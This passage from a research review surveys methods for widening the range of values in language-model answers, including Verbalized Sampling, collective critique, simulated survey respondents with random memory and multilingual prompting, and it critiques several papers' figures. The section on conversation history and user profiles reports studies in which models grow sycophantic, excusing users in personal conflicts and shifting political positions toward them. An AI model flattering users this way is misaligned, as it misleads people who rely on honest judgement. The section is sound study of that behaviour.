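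To test whether such sets are better for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and prepared three versions of the candidate replies. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always prefers the reply that best fits one value, for example the most traditional reply. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect on the value in question. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

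| Value to be learned | Independent replies from one model | Independent replies from 21 models | Replies written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Drawing on 21 models helped far less than asking one model for four different replies. The researchers also tried three other methods and a larger Llama, and the joint replies gave the best result in every combination except one. (The exception was showing the smaller model ten examples of survival preferences in its prompt, without any training. It then won only 43% of comparisons.)

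The experiment isolates the effect of the candidate replies well because it used the same annotator throughout. But that annotator was a program with one fixed preference, and it also did the marking. Real people are less consistent, and their choices also depend on style and usefulness, so the study does not show that a model trained on their choices would reproduce their disagreements. Zhang, Milli and colleagues consider the case for joint replies weaker than the case against independent ones, because they tested only two value dimensions.

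The human choices come from the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In total, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among one default reply and three replies that the model wrote together. In later turns, the model wrote all four together. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same set of replies, which earlier preference datasets rarely allow. But the sample is not representative. Every annotator had to know some English, most were highly educated, and 69% of those in India were men. A subset of 2,215 annotators is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

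### Collective critique and self-voting

An earlier method also had a model diversify its own output, but for lists of people rather than opinions. Asked to recommend a few chief executives to follow, Google's Flan-PaLM named Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, developed a procedure they call collective critique and self-voting:

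1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It receives its answer back with an instruction to identify ways in which the answer lacks diversity and suggest an improvement. The researchers sample five such critiques.
3. The model receives all the critiques as a list and rewrites its answer to address them. The researchers again sample five drafts.
4. The model sees the drafts side by side and votes, over several samples, for the one that is most diverse and best answers the question. The draft with the most votes becomes the answer.

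The cycle can repeat, but the main results come from a single round. The test requests covered 105 professions, and the score was the entropy, in bits, of the gender and ethnicity of the people named. Ethnic entropy rose from 0.04 to 0.76 and gender entropy from 0.02 to 0.33. Adding an instruction to answer with diversity had almost no effect (0.10 for ethnicity and 0.03 for gender). Most of the gain came from pooling several critiques, and the vote added a little more.

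Part of the improvement came from Flan-PaLM naming people more often. It originally did so in reply to only 26% of the prompts, and the scoring gave every other reply an entropy of zero. With the new procedure, it named people 93% of the time. Among replies that did name someone, ethnic entropy works out at about 0.15 before and 0.82 after, which is still a large gain. Five worked examples in an ordinary prompt did equally well on ethnicity (0.77), but when the requests changed to cultural topics such as favourite cities, human raters saw hardly any benefit from the examples and a clear benefit from the critiques.

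Lahoti and colleagues also checked whether the method adds diversity where it shouldn't. When asked for female musicians, the model should vary ethnicity but not gender, and with critiques it largely did. Value questions are harder to check this way because a question about divorce, for example, doesn't specify which views belong in the answer. Wang and colleagues later reused the list of professions to test multilingual prompts, and the method serves as a baseline for the random-memory approach. Its elaborate procedure may no longer be necessary, since a plain request for diversity failed with Flan-PaLM but a similar one worked with the models of 2025.

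### Verbalized Sampling

A prompt can also ask for probabilities along with the answers. The prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability. The model is told to draw them either from the full range of possible responses or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10.

The method comes with a theory of why models repeat themselves. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so when they rate replies, they may reward typical wording as well as quality. If y is a reply to the prompt x, the reward that a model learns from their ratings is then

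r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. RLHF maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The probabilities that achieve the maximum are proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

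Among equally useful replies the second factor is constant, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, much as a low temperature would. If a base model gives three equally useful answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a γ of 3 turns these into 78%, 17% and 5%, even if no annotator prefers the first answer for its content.

To test for such a taste, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of this effect could be a reward for quality, however, because a more typical reply may also be clearer, even if it is no more correct.

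The theory also covers only preference training. In a test on poems using Tulu 3 at successive stages of training, diversity (one minus the average cosine similarity) fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after supervised instruction tuning, then to 11% after preference training. The larger loss came with instruction tuning, as it did in Ziaei's survey test. Verbalized Sampling kept diversity at around 30% after every stage.

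The proposed explanation for why stating probabilities helps is that training narrows the response to each kind of request separately. The most typical response to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a plausible distribution. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average probabilities it gave were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12).

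The benefit of asking for probabilities, beyond simply asking for a list, is less clear. Human raters scored the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, single requests scored 1.83, lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01, so nearly all of the gain came from the list. For stories the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so most of the gain came from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling performed about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt 78%. Most of that difference came from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since a plain request placed there covered only 76%.

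None of these tasks is a value question. The closest one simulates 200 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. When models playing the potential donor first wrote several candidate replies with probabilities, the distribution of their donations was closer to the human distribution. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model that the researchers had trained on 739 real conversations of this kind.

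### Stated and sampled distributions

For survey questions, a model can also state the percentage for each answer directly, instead of answering as a respondent. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared this with two ways of sampling. In one, the model writes a string of 30 answers in a single reply (for example, ABBBAC...). The other uses the probabilities of the answer tokens in place of many separate runs.

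The questions came from US opinion polls, the World Values Survey, Pew's international surveys, and a new survey about the books people would like to read. The models had to match the distribution of answers from a specified group, such as Democrats, women or the people of a country. The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the group's shares for each answer. It equals the proportion of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

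| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would produce an error of 0.363. Stated percentages had a lower error than this with every model, while token probabilities had a higher one with every model for which they were available. Some of the gap between the first two columns is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an average error of 0.115. The poor results for token probabilities are harder to dismiss, because when Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip, the token probabilities still didn't match it, while stated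 percentages and written sequences came much closer. Rescaling the token probabilities with a temperature cut GPT-4's error to 0.273 but left Llama's at 0.469.

A model can therefore hold better information about a population than its repeated answers show. Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state the percentages and using ordinary software to make the random draws. These estimates are still rough. On the US polls and the book survey, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for human volunteers guessing the same figures, and people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think. The models tested are also at least two years old. Kambhatla (2026), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, has since extended such comparisons to many models and prompting strategies, and reports results for separate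 groups as well as the average.

### Variety with the wrong weights

A set of four different replies gives each position one place, however many people hold it. Like choosing survey options at random with equal probability, using the same instruction for every question brings a model closer to people where they disagree but takes it further away where they largely agree. The tail version of Verbalized Sampling will distort the answers to questions with a clear majority view, since it excludes any answer with a probability of 0.10 or more. This distortion is acceptable when the purpose is to show a range of views (the Overton aim), but not when the answers are meant to represent a population.

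In the Community Alignment survey, Americans chose the default reply 61% of the time, although the other three options were written to differ in values. The contrasting replies were evidently not what most of them usually wanted. They may have preferred the default for its style, though, and choosing a reply is not the same as stating a belief.

Stated percentages can be wrong in systematic ways too. Models estimated that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25% "very likely", but the real figures were 33% and 12%. The models had exaggerated a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. Giving them the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error, and brought the answers of every model except GPT-3.5 closer to people's. This correction requires survey data, which a model prompted only for variety doesn't have.

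Invented positions are harder to detect than wrong weights. In the Verbalized Sampling tests, answers to questions such as "Name a US state" remained almost entirely correct as variety increased, but those questions have a list of right answers to check against. The options in a multiple-choice survey question at least limit what a model can make up. In free text, a model can produce a fourth view on divorce because the prompt asked for four, and the closest thing to a check is to ask people whether they hold it. In the pilot for the Community Alignment survey, about 200 people per country could write their own reply when none of those offered suited them, which tests for missing positions. Testing for invented ones would require letting respondents reject each view a model proposes.

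## Simulated respondents with a random memory

People usually answer a survey question after many others, and what they remember of those may change their answer. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) imitate this in *Towards realistic evaluation of cultural value alignment in large language models* with a procedure called the Diversity-Enhanced Framework. It turns one model into many simulated respondents by varying the city each respondent lives in, the way the software picks words, and the respondent's memory, meaning the earlier questions and answers that stay in the prompt.

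The test used 1,153 questions, 613 from surveys of Americans and 540 from surveys of Chinese people. The questions came from the World Values Survey, the General Social Surveys of both countries, the Pew Research Center and several other pollsters. Some questions allow one answer, some allow several, and some ask for a rating on a scale. Ten of the eleven models were open, mostly with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered each country's questions 20 times, for a total of about 23,000 answers each.

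### From one question to the next

The prompt tells the model to act as a citizen of the United States or China, to mark its choice with "Answer:" and then to explain it. For each question, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws three settings at random: a limit on the memory (0 to 15 past answers), the number of beams (up to 5), and whether sampling is on or off.
2. It draws a city, following the distribution of the human participants, and adds it to the description of the citizen.
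3. It puts the stored memory into the prompt, followed by the new question.
4. The model writes its answer and explanation.
5. The program cleans the memory. It deletes any reply in which the model failed to give an answer, and cuts the explanations from the others.
6. If the memory still holds more answers than the limit allows, the program keeps a random selection.

Beam search develops several partial replies, called beams, side by side instead of committing to one token at a time, and returns the one with the highest overall probability. With sampling off, the same prompt always produces the same reply. Liu and colleagues remove failed replies from the memory because those replies tended to spoil later answers, and they drop the explanations so that more answers fit.

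In an invented example, two simulated Americans give different answers to the World Values Survey question about greater respect for authority. The first lives in Columbus, Ohio, and its memory holds three answers: religion is very important, children should learn obedience, and most people can't be trusted. With sampling off and four beams, the model answers "good". The second lives in Portland, Oregon, and its memory holds only the answer that divorce is always justifiable. With sampling on, the model answers "don't mind". The first respondent now has four answers in memory. If the limit is two, the program deletes two at random, and the respondent's answer to the next question, on abortion, may depend on whether the answer about religion was deleted.

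No person gave any of the answers in these memories. They result from small chance differences earlier in the questionnaire, such as a different city or an unlikely token, which the memory carries into later questions. The respondents are also less like people than the example suggests, because the algorithm as printed repeats every random draw for each question. A respondent could live in Ohio for one question and in Texas for the next.

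### More variety than the alternatives, but not the closest match

Liu and colleagues compared the framework with three other methods on two models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 8B. One method, which Cao and colleagues published in 2023, prompts the model to say what the average person in a country prefers. The other two adapt collective critique, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft. In one version the model gives a single answer per run, and in the other it lists 20 answers at once. The divergence is a form of KL divergence from the human answers, averaged over nine value dimensions such as individualism and tradition, and lower values are better.

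| Method | Diversity score | Divergence, Mistral | Divergence, Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-person question | 0% | 6.36 | 5.63 |
| Collective critique, single answer | 0% | 3.78 | 3.01 |
| Collective critique, list of 20 | 19.2% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Diversity-Enhanced Framework | about 89.8% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The framework has by far the highest diversity score, but the list of 20 diverges less from people's answers, both overall and on eight of the nine dimensions. In a blog post about the work, *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Liu (2025) omits this result and says the framework has the lowest divergence of all.

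According to the paper, the models mostly repeated the options in the question, whichever country they were supposed to represent, so the list's success is not a sign of cultural insight. Repeating the options is close to guessing evenly among them, which can score well whenever people are divided. Liu and colleagues prefer their framework because it supplies explanations and its answers have a clear peak. But a peak is useful only if it falls on people's preferred option, and the models' answers matched that option on fewer than 15% of the US questions and about 30% of the Chinese ones. On a question with five options, blind guessing would match 20% of the time.

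The two models' results for the list are also identical to two decimal places, on the diversity score and all nine dimensions. This could happen if both models copied out the options, or it could be a transcription error. Either way, the second row of figures adds no independent evidence.

Across the eleven models, the framework's average divergence ranged from 0.77 for Dolphin to 1.76 for the base model Llama 3 8B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.06. The paper concludes that the Mistral family understands American and Chinese values better than the Llama 3 family, with p-values below 0.01 for both countries. The reported degrees of freedom imply 27 scores per family, presumably three models times nine dimensions. If so, the test treats nine scores from the same model as if they came from nine different models, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025)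 reprint the figures in *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* and suggest that the Mistral architecture may explain the advantage, but a handful of related models, each trained on different data, can't show this.

### Removing one component at a time

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that switches off one component at a time, to find out which of the three changes produces the variety.

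| Version | Diversity score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the model | 0% | 2.23 |
| Framework without memory | 3.3% | 2.06 |
| Framework without random decoding settings | 67.3% | 2.04 |
| Framework without random city | 78.3% | 2.16 |
| Full framework | 79.8% | 2.00 |

Without memory, the diversity score falls from 79.8% to 3.3%, but the divergence rises by only 0.06. Memory therefore produced nearly all the variety but little of the closeness to people. Removing the random city barely changes the diversity score but raises the divergence by 0.16, compared with a total improvement of 0.23. This may be because the city is the only one of the three components that uses any information about the human sample. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences in divergence may be noise.

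Liu and colleagues write that the memory mechanism alone can generate a diversity of up to 76.5%, which is the difference between 79.8% and 3.3%. But the ablation doesn't test memory alone, and the components may well depend on one another. If all 20 respondents had the same city and the same fixed decoding settings, they would give the same first answer, and only the random deletions could make their later answers differ.

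The ablation results are also inconsistent with the main results. The full framework scores 79.8% in the ablation and 89.8% in the main results, with divergences of 2.00 and about 0.8 respectively. The paper says the design is the same but doesn't name the model used for the ablation. The ablation figures can therefore be compared with one another, but not with those in the earlier table.

An important control is also missing. Changing the memory also changes the text before the question, and the Wikipedia test by Murthy and colleagues showed that even irrelevant text can widen the spread of answers. Filling the memory with random answers, or with text of the same length on another subject, would show whether the model draws on the views in its memory, as a person with a history would, or merely reacts to changes in the text before the question.

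### Nineteen different answers to a multiple-choice question

The paper defines its diversity score as

D = (n_diff − n_ques) / (n_test × n_ques),

where n_diff is the number of different responses, n_ques the number of questions and n_test the number of runs, here 20. If every run gives the same answer, there is one response per question and D is 0. The paper gives the maximum as 1, but even 20 different responses to every question would produce only 19/20, or 95%.

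Rearranging the formula gives 1 + 20D as the average number of different responses per question. The framework's 89.8% therefore corresponds to almost 19 different responses out of 20. Ordinary survey questions do not have 19 options. If every question had ten options and all ten were chosen, D would be 45%. Only questions that allow several answers offer enough combinations, and they are one of the three types in the dataset.

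The score therefore probably counts differences in wording, so that "2", "Agree" and "2. Agree" would be three responses. The arithmetic suggests this, but the paper doesn't define "different response", and the counting routine in the linked code would show whether it is right. In the ablation without memory, though, the score implies only 1.7 different responses per question. Sampling was presumably on in about half the runs, and explanations sampled at temperature 1 would almost never match word for word, so the count can hardly include them. Perhaps it covers only the text of the answer, and a memory full of differently worded answers leads the model to vary its own wording.

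The list method's 19.2% implies 4.8 different responses per question, about as many as a typical question has options. If those responses differ in the option chosen, while the framework's differ mostly in wording, the gap between 19.2% and 89.8% is weak evidence about the range of opinions. A perfect simulation of a population on a five-option question would score at most 20%. For comparisons with people, Liu and colleagues would have done better to report the entropy of the chosen options alongside that of the human answers.

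Varied replies can also contain errors. GPT-3.5 checked 1% of the replies for several kinds of failure, and most models had significant problems with two of them, expressing conflicting values and making false factual claims.

### An unusual divergence formula

The formula in the paper differs from that of ordinary KL divergence:

Σ p_model(i) ln( P_model(i) / P_human(i) ),

where p is the share of option i, but P is the cumulative share, meaning the share of option i and all the options before it. With the invented human split of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that always picks option 4 would get a perfect 0, because both cumulative shares reach 100% at the last option. Its ordinary KL divergence is 2.30. A model that reverses the human split would score −0.43, which is apparently better than perfect. Turning the list of options around would change these scores, even if nobody's opinion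 changed.

The error may be only in the notation, and the code may calculate the ordinary version. Even then, the paper's treatment of zeros would be unusual. When a model gives an answer whose human share is zero, the divergence is infinite, and the program replaces it with the largest finite value plus one. The program also enters a zero wherever the survey report has no figure for an option. Under the ordinary formula, a model that gives the same answer in all 20 runs would reach the 6.36 reported for the average-person question only if about one person in 600 shared that answer. Models are unlikely to make such rare choices on question after question, so replaced infinities probably account for much of the score. The framework's large lead over the two single-answer methods therefore comes partly from how the paper treats zeros.

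### Step-by-step recall

Earlier answers can serve the opposite purpose, as a list of things not to repeat. *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses them this way in a method called step-by-step recall, where the prompt includes earlier answers to the same question and asks for further opinions from different people. The memory in Liu's framework instead holds answers to other questions, and the model is not instructed to differ from them.

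The procedure starts with a statement such as "It's okay to have privacy". The model writes one opinion, which consists of a stance (agree or disagree), a few criteria and a reason. If it agrees, its criteria might be "personal boundaries" and "autonomy". The model's opinion then goes back into the prompt with a request for opinions from two different people, so the model has to supply the second. The number of opinions requested rises from 2 to 20 in steps of three, to find the saturation point, at which the model has no new perspectives left.

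To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4 group criteria with similar meanings, then counted the groups. On social norms and on claims from an online debating forum, 20 opinions yielded about eight groups for agreement and seven for disagreement. Judging whether a text is hate speech yielded four or five groups for each verdict. Continuing a short story yielded about 20, so more open tasks left more room for variety. The saturation point is uncertain because the curves were still rising when the procedure stopped at 20 opinions. The groups are also approximate, since two human checkers accepted about 81% of them.

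Crowdworkers also wrote as many opinions as they could on some of the same statements. Together they covered 9 to 11 groups per stance, compared with about eight for GPT-4. A single person usually covered fewer groups than GPT-4, but two people together could match it. The content differed somewhat, since opinions disagreeing with a social norm most often cited freedom and autonomy when models wrote them and personal growth when people did.

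Hayati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the opinions resemble those that people hold in the real world. The proportions, at least, do not seem to. GPT-4 gave 20 opinions on each of 200 social norms, with equal numbers agreeing and disagreeing for all but one of the norms. The statements include "It's good to be a hard worker", on which the public is surely not evenly divided. As with other prompts that ask for variety, the number of opinions on each side does not show how many people hold them.

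### Links between a respondent's answers

A fairer test of a memory might measure how a respondent's answers to different questions are related. Someone who considers religion very important is more likely than others to disapprove of abortion, and a survey simulation should reproduce such correlations. The divergence in Liu's paper can't detect them because it compares answers one question at a time.

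*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) examines this trade-off with models fine-tuned on a European social survey and an international survey of teachers. Models that answered a questionnaire in order, with their earlier answers in the prompt, captured the relationships between answers better than models that answered each question separately, but they usually matched the distribution of answers to each question less well. This fits the ablation, in which memory did little to improve the match on single questions. A memory with random gaps may not preserve the relationships between answers, since each deletion may remove an answer that the next one should agree with.

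The memory can also come from a real person. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives the model a Baltimore resident's profile and answers from 2025, then asks new questions. Here, differences between memories reflect differences between people, and the researchers can compare each simulated answer with the resident's later answer. *SCBO* (2026) combines the two sources. It supplies some of a respondent's real answers and puts several new questions into one prompt, so the model can consider its own earlier answers when it answers the later questions.

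In any such design, the order of the questions matters. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had Gemini answer a media survey as 1,144 Korean personas, with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. Up to 14% of the personas changed their answer to a given question from one run to the next when the order was fixed, and up to 32% did when it was random. Some of the variety in a simulation with memory may likewise come from question order rather than culture.

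### Conversation history and stored user profiles

Outside surveys, many chatbots now keep long conversations in the prompt or store notes about a user for later sessions. Both kinds of memory can change their answers to value questions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long task and counted how often the stated position changed.

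After debating another model for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or a request that one of them considered unsafe, GPT-5 changed its position 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9% of the time. Half of the items were unsafe requests, so these figures mix changes of moral opinion with changes in willingness to comply. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, the six models tested changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their answers to 51 political questions. When the models researched a topic themselves, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers, compared with 13.5% after reading. GPT-5's answers to these questions are therefore fairly stable from run to run, and chance alone can't explain the effect of the texts.

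A user's own history tends to move a model's answers towards the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students, about 90 queries each. Five models then judged ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Without history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with that person in 30% of its replies. A stored profile summarising the student's chats raised this rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

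For these three models, the full chat history had a much smaller effect (12, 2 and 4 points) than the profile. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable even after unrelated synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. As with the random memory, some of the change came just from having more text in the prompt.

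Jain and colleagues also had two models explain possible government policies on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. Chat history made no significant difference overall, but where a model had correctly inferred a student's views, the rating rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two ways this can happen: a user can state an opinion, or can mention only an identity, from which the model has to guess the opinion using a stereotype. Both shifted the models' political positions, and the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two.

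More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) confirmed that user profiles affect models' answers. Placing a matching profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, and the rate rose in all 14 models. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question.

It is harder to say when such a shift is a fault. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy for questions that call for a neutral, factual answer, independent of the user's beliefs. Many value questions have no such answer, and a user who asks for advice may want it to fit their own values, as steerable pluralism allows. *OP-Bench* (2026) counts it as a fault when a model consistently takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas, whatever the circumstances. By that standard, a model can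 consider a user's religion as long as it doesn't always find the user blameless.

Personal memory can increase diversity between users while narrowing the range of views each user sees. If a religious and a secular user ask about divorce, their answers may differ more than they would without memory, but each user may hear less of the opposing view. A diversity score that pools many users' answers would still improve. Outsiders would also find it hard to trace the cause because, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), OpenAI's help pages do not explain how ChatGPT selects memories from a user's chat history.

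## Asking and reasoning in several languages

Language models learn from text in many languages, and the people who wrote the Hindi or Arabic text presumably hold different values from those who wrote the English text. If a model has learned to associate each language with its writers' values, asking the same value question in several languages would be an easy way to collect those values. But the model may also handle a translated prompt less well, and its answer may change for reasons unrelated to culture.

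An early study found a large effect but could not tell these explanations apart. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, put the 24 questions of Hofstede's current questionnaire to six open models in English and Chinese. Each model answered as 54 simulated people, who differed in nationality, gender and age. Changing the nationality moved the answers much less than real nations differ, and changing the language had a larger effect than changing the nationality. On a scale where 1 is the typical distance between real countries, the gap between a model's English and Chinese answers was between 0.58 and 1.36. But shuffling the answer options produced gaps of 0.23 to 1.03, and for two of the six models it mattered more than changing the language. Zhong and colleagues did not check whether the Chinese answers were closer to those of Chinese people. They also found large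 differences between models of different sizes from the same family, even where the training data were the same, so the questionnaire may partly measure how well a model understands the questions.

### Multilingual prompting

Wang and colleagues use this sensitivity to language as a way of widening a model's answers. Their method, multilingual prompting, has three steps:

1. Write one version of the prompt for each language, with a cultural cue, and translate it. The basic cue is a sentence such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant". The enhanced version adds a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, so the model becomes Huimin Chen from Beijing, who likes Peking duck, or Emily Foster from New York, who likes pizza.
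2. Have the model answer each version separately, and translate the answers back into English.
3. Combine the answers. The experiments simply put them together, but an application could also summarise them or pick one at random.

The main tests used English, Chinese and Japanese, because the researchers speak all three. They also tried multicultural prompting, which uses the same cues but keeps everything in English. Comparing the two methods shows how much translation contributes.

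The value questions used statements about social norms, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret", limited to those that 25% to 75% of human annotators accept. People disagree about these statements, so varied answers are appropriate. Every method produced three answers per statement, each chosen from four options: two reasons to agree and two to disagree. The random personas were a Hollywood hiring manager, a biologist and a nightclub security guard. Step-by-step recall, which shows a model its earlier answers, does not suit a task with a single choice. The table gives the normalised entropy of the four options, averaged over the statements.

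| Prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, three wordings | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| English, temperature 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.236 |
| English, random personas | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| English, enhanced cultural cues | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.280 | 0.164 |
| Three languages, basic cue | 0.249 | 0.299 | 0.262 | 0.555 |
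| Three languages, enhanced cues | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.471 |

Multilingual prompts gave the most varied answers with every model. But with GPT-4o, the enhanced cues alone raised the diversity score from 0.079 to 0.280, and translating them added only 0.020. The cues also account for about nine tenths of the gain with the larger Llama, while most of the gain with GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama came from translation. Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that the increase is mainly due to using several languages, but this is true only of these two smaller models. In preliminary tests, translation without any cue did not increase diversity, so even the basic version includes a cue.

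The English prompts ask for the most appropriate choice given the model's social and cultural background, while the Chinese and Japanese translations ask for a judgement based on the model's cultural and social knowledge. This difference in instructions, rather than the change of language, could account for some of the effect.

### How much disagreement three answers can show

The scores are easier to interpret when they cover only whether each answer agrees with the statement, not its reasons. Wang and colleagues divide the entropy by the largest value that three answers can reach, so a statement scores 0 if the answers match and 1 if they split. The average score is therefore the share of statements on which the answers split. For GPT-4o, that share was 7.6% with reworded English prompts and 24.7% with enhanced multilingual ones.

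The human figures used to select the statements allow a rough comparison with disagreement among people. If a share p of people accept a statement, three people chosen at random will split on it with probability 3p(1 − p). This is 56% when a quarter of people accept the statement and 75% when half do. Even with the best prompts, GPT-4o's answers therefore conflicted less than half as often as those of three random annotators would. The smaller Llama came closer, at 47%, but its answers are also the most likely to change because the model understands a question poorly.

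Going from three languages to five increased diversity further. GPT-4o's diversity rose more when the added languages had a lot of training text, such as Spanish and French, while GPT-4o mini's rose more with Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. Neither Llama model handled those four languages well enough to be included. GPT-4o mini's result could mean that text in less common languages contains views missing from the English text, or that a small model's answers are less predictable in languages it handles less well.

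The experiment cannot show which of these readings is right, because Wang and colleagues never compared the answers to the Japanese prompt, for example, with the opinions of Japanese people. They wanted diversity in general, not a faithful copy of each culture. They note that Kwok and colleagues had earlier attempted faithful copies by simulating people of different nationalities, and found that prompts in the native language made the match worse.

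### Invented names and wrong sums

Translation had a clearer benefit in a second, factual task, in which the models named ten people in a given profession. The 105 requests came from Lahoti and colleagues' work on collective critique. With three languages and the basic cue, the average normalised entropy of the nationalities, ethnicities and regions rose from 0.315 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, though the added variety is useful only if the people named are real.

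Wang and colleagues therefore took 105 Chinese names from each method and had three crowdworkers in the United States look up each one on Google and Wikipedia. With the basic cue, 87.6% of the names from Chinese prompts belonged to someone in the right profession, compared with 73.3% of those from English prompts. With the enhanced cues, the figures were 92.4% and 81.0%. Both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce in samples this size. The workers only had to be fluent in English, so some names counted as invented may belong to real people little known outside China.

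The model evidently retrieves facts about China more reliably in Chinese, probably because Chinese text mentions Chinese singers and scientists more often. This test doesn't show whether the same is true of values. A model can name Chinese singers and still answer a question about divorce in much the same way in Chinese and English.

As a check on accuracy, the models also solved school maths problems in one language or several. GPT-4o mini did about equally well either way, but GPT-4o and the larger Llama scored about 5% lower with several languages. The correct answer to a maths problem is the same in every language, so this drop must come from the prompts. The models may make similar mistakes on value questions, where the mistakes count as diversity because nobody can mark them as wrong.

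### Changing only the language of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and Zhang keep the question and answer in English and change only the language of the reasoning. This avoids errors in translating the question or the answer, and the prompt contains no hint about nationality.

Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, the program inserts the words "Okay, the user is asking" in the chosen language, and the model continues reasoning in that language. After the marker that closes the reasoning, the program inserts an English sentence stating that the answer will be in English only. According to language-identification software, on average at least 98% of the reasoning was in the intended language and at least 95% of the output was in English.

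The tests covered 15 languages and four open models, three from the Qwen3 family and one from DeepSeek. Each model replied 15 times per language to each of 100 open-ended requests, and a classifier counted the distinct replies. Reasoning in a language other than English raised the average share of distinct replies by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. The table gives the share for some languages, averaged over the four models.

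| Language of reasoning | Distinct replies |
|---|---|
| English | 32.0% |
| Chinese | 34.2% |
| Malay | 34.6% |
| French | 36.6% |
| Occitan | 40.3% |
| Tagalog | 41.2% |
| Norwegian | 41.7% |
| Hebrew | 42.8% |

To explain the differences, Xu and Zhang examined the vectors that a model uses to represent each token at each layer. They averaged these vectors over all the reasoning in one language and measured its distance from the English average (1 minus the cosine similarity). Replies were more varied when the models reasoned in languages further from English by this measure, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 depending on the model.

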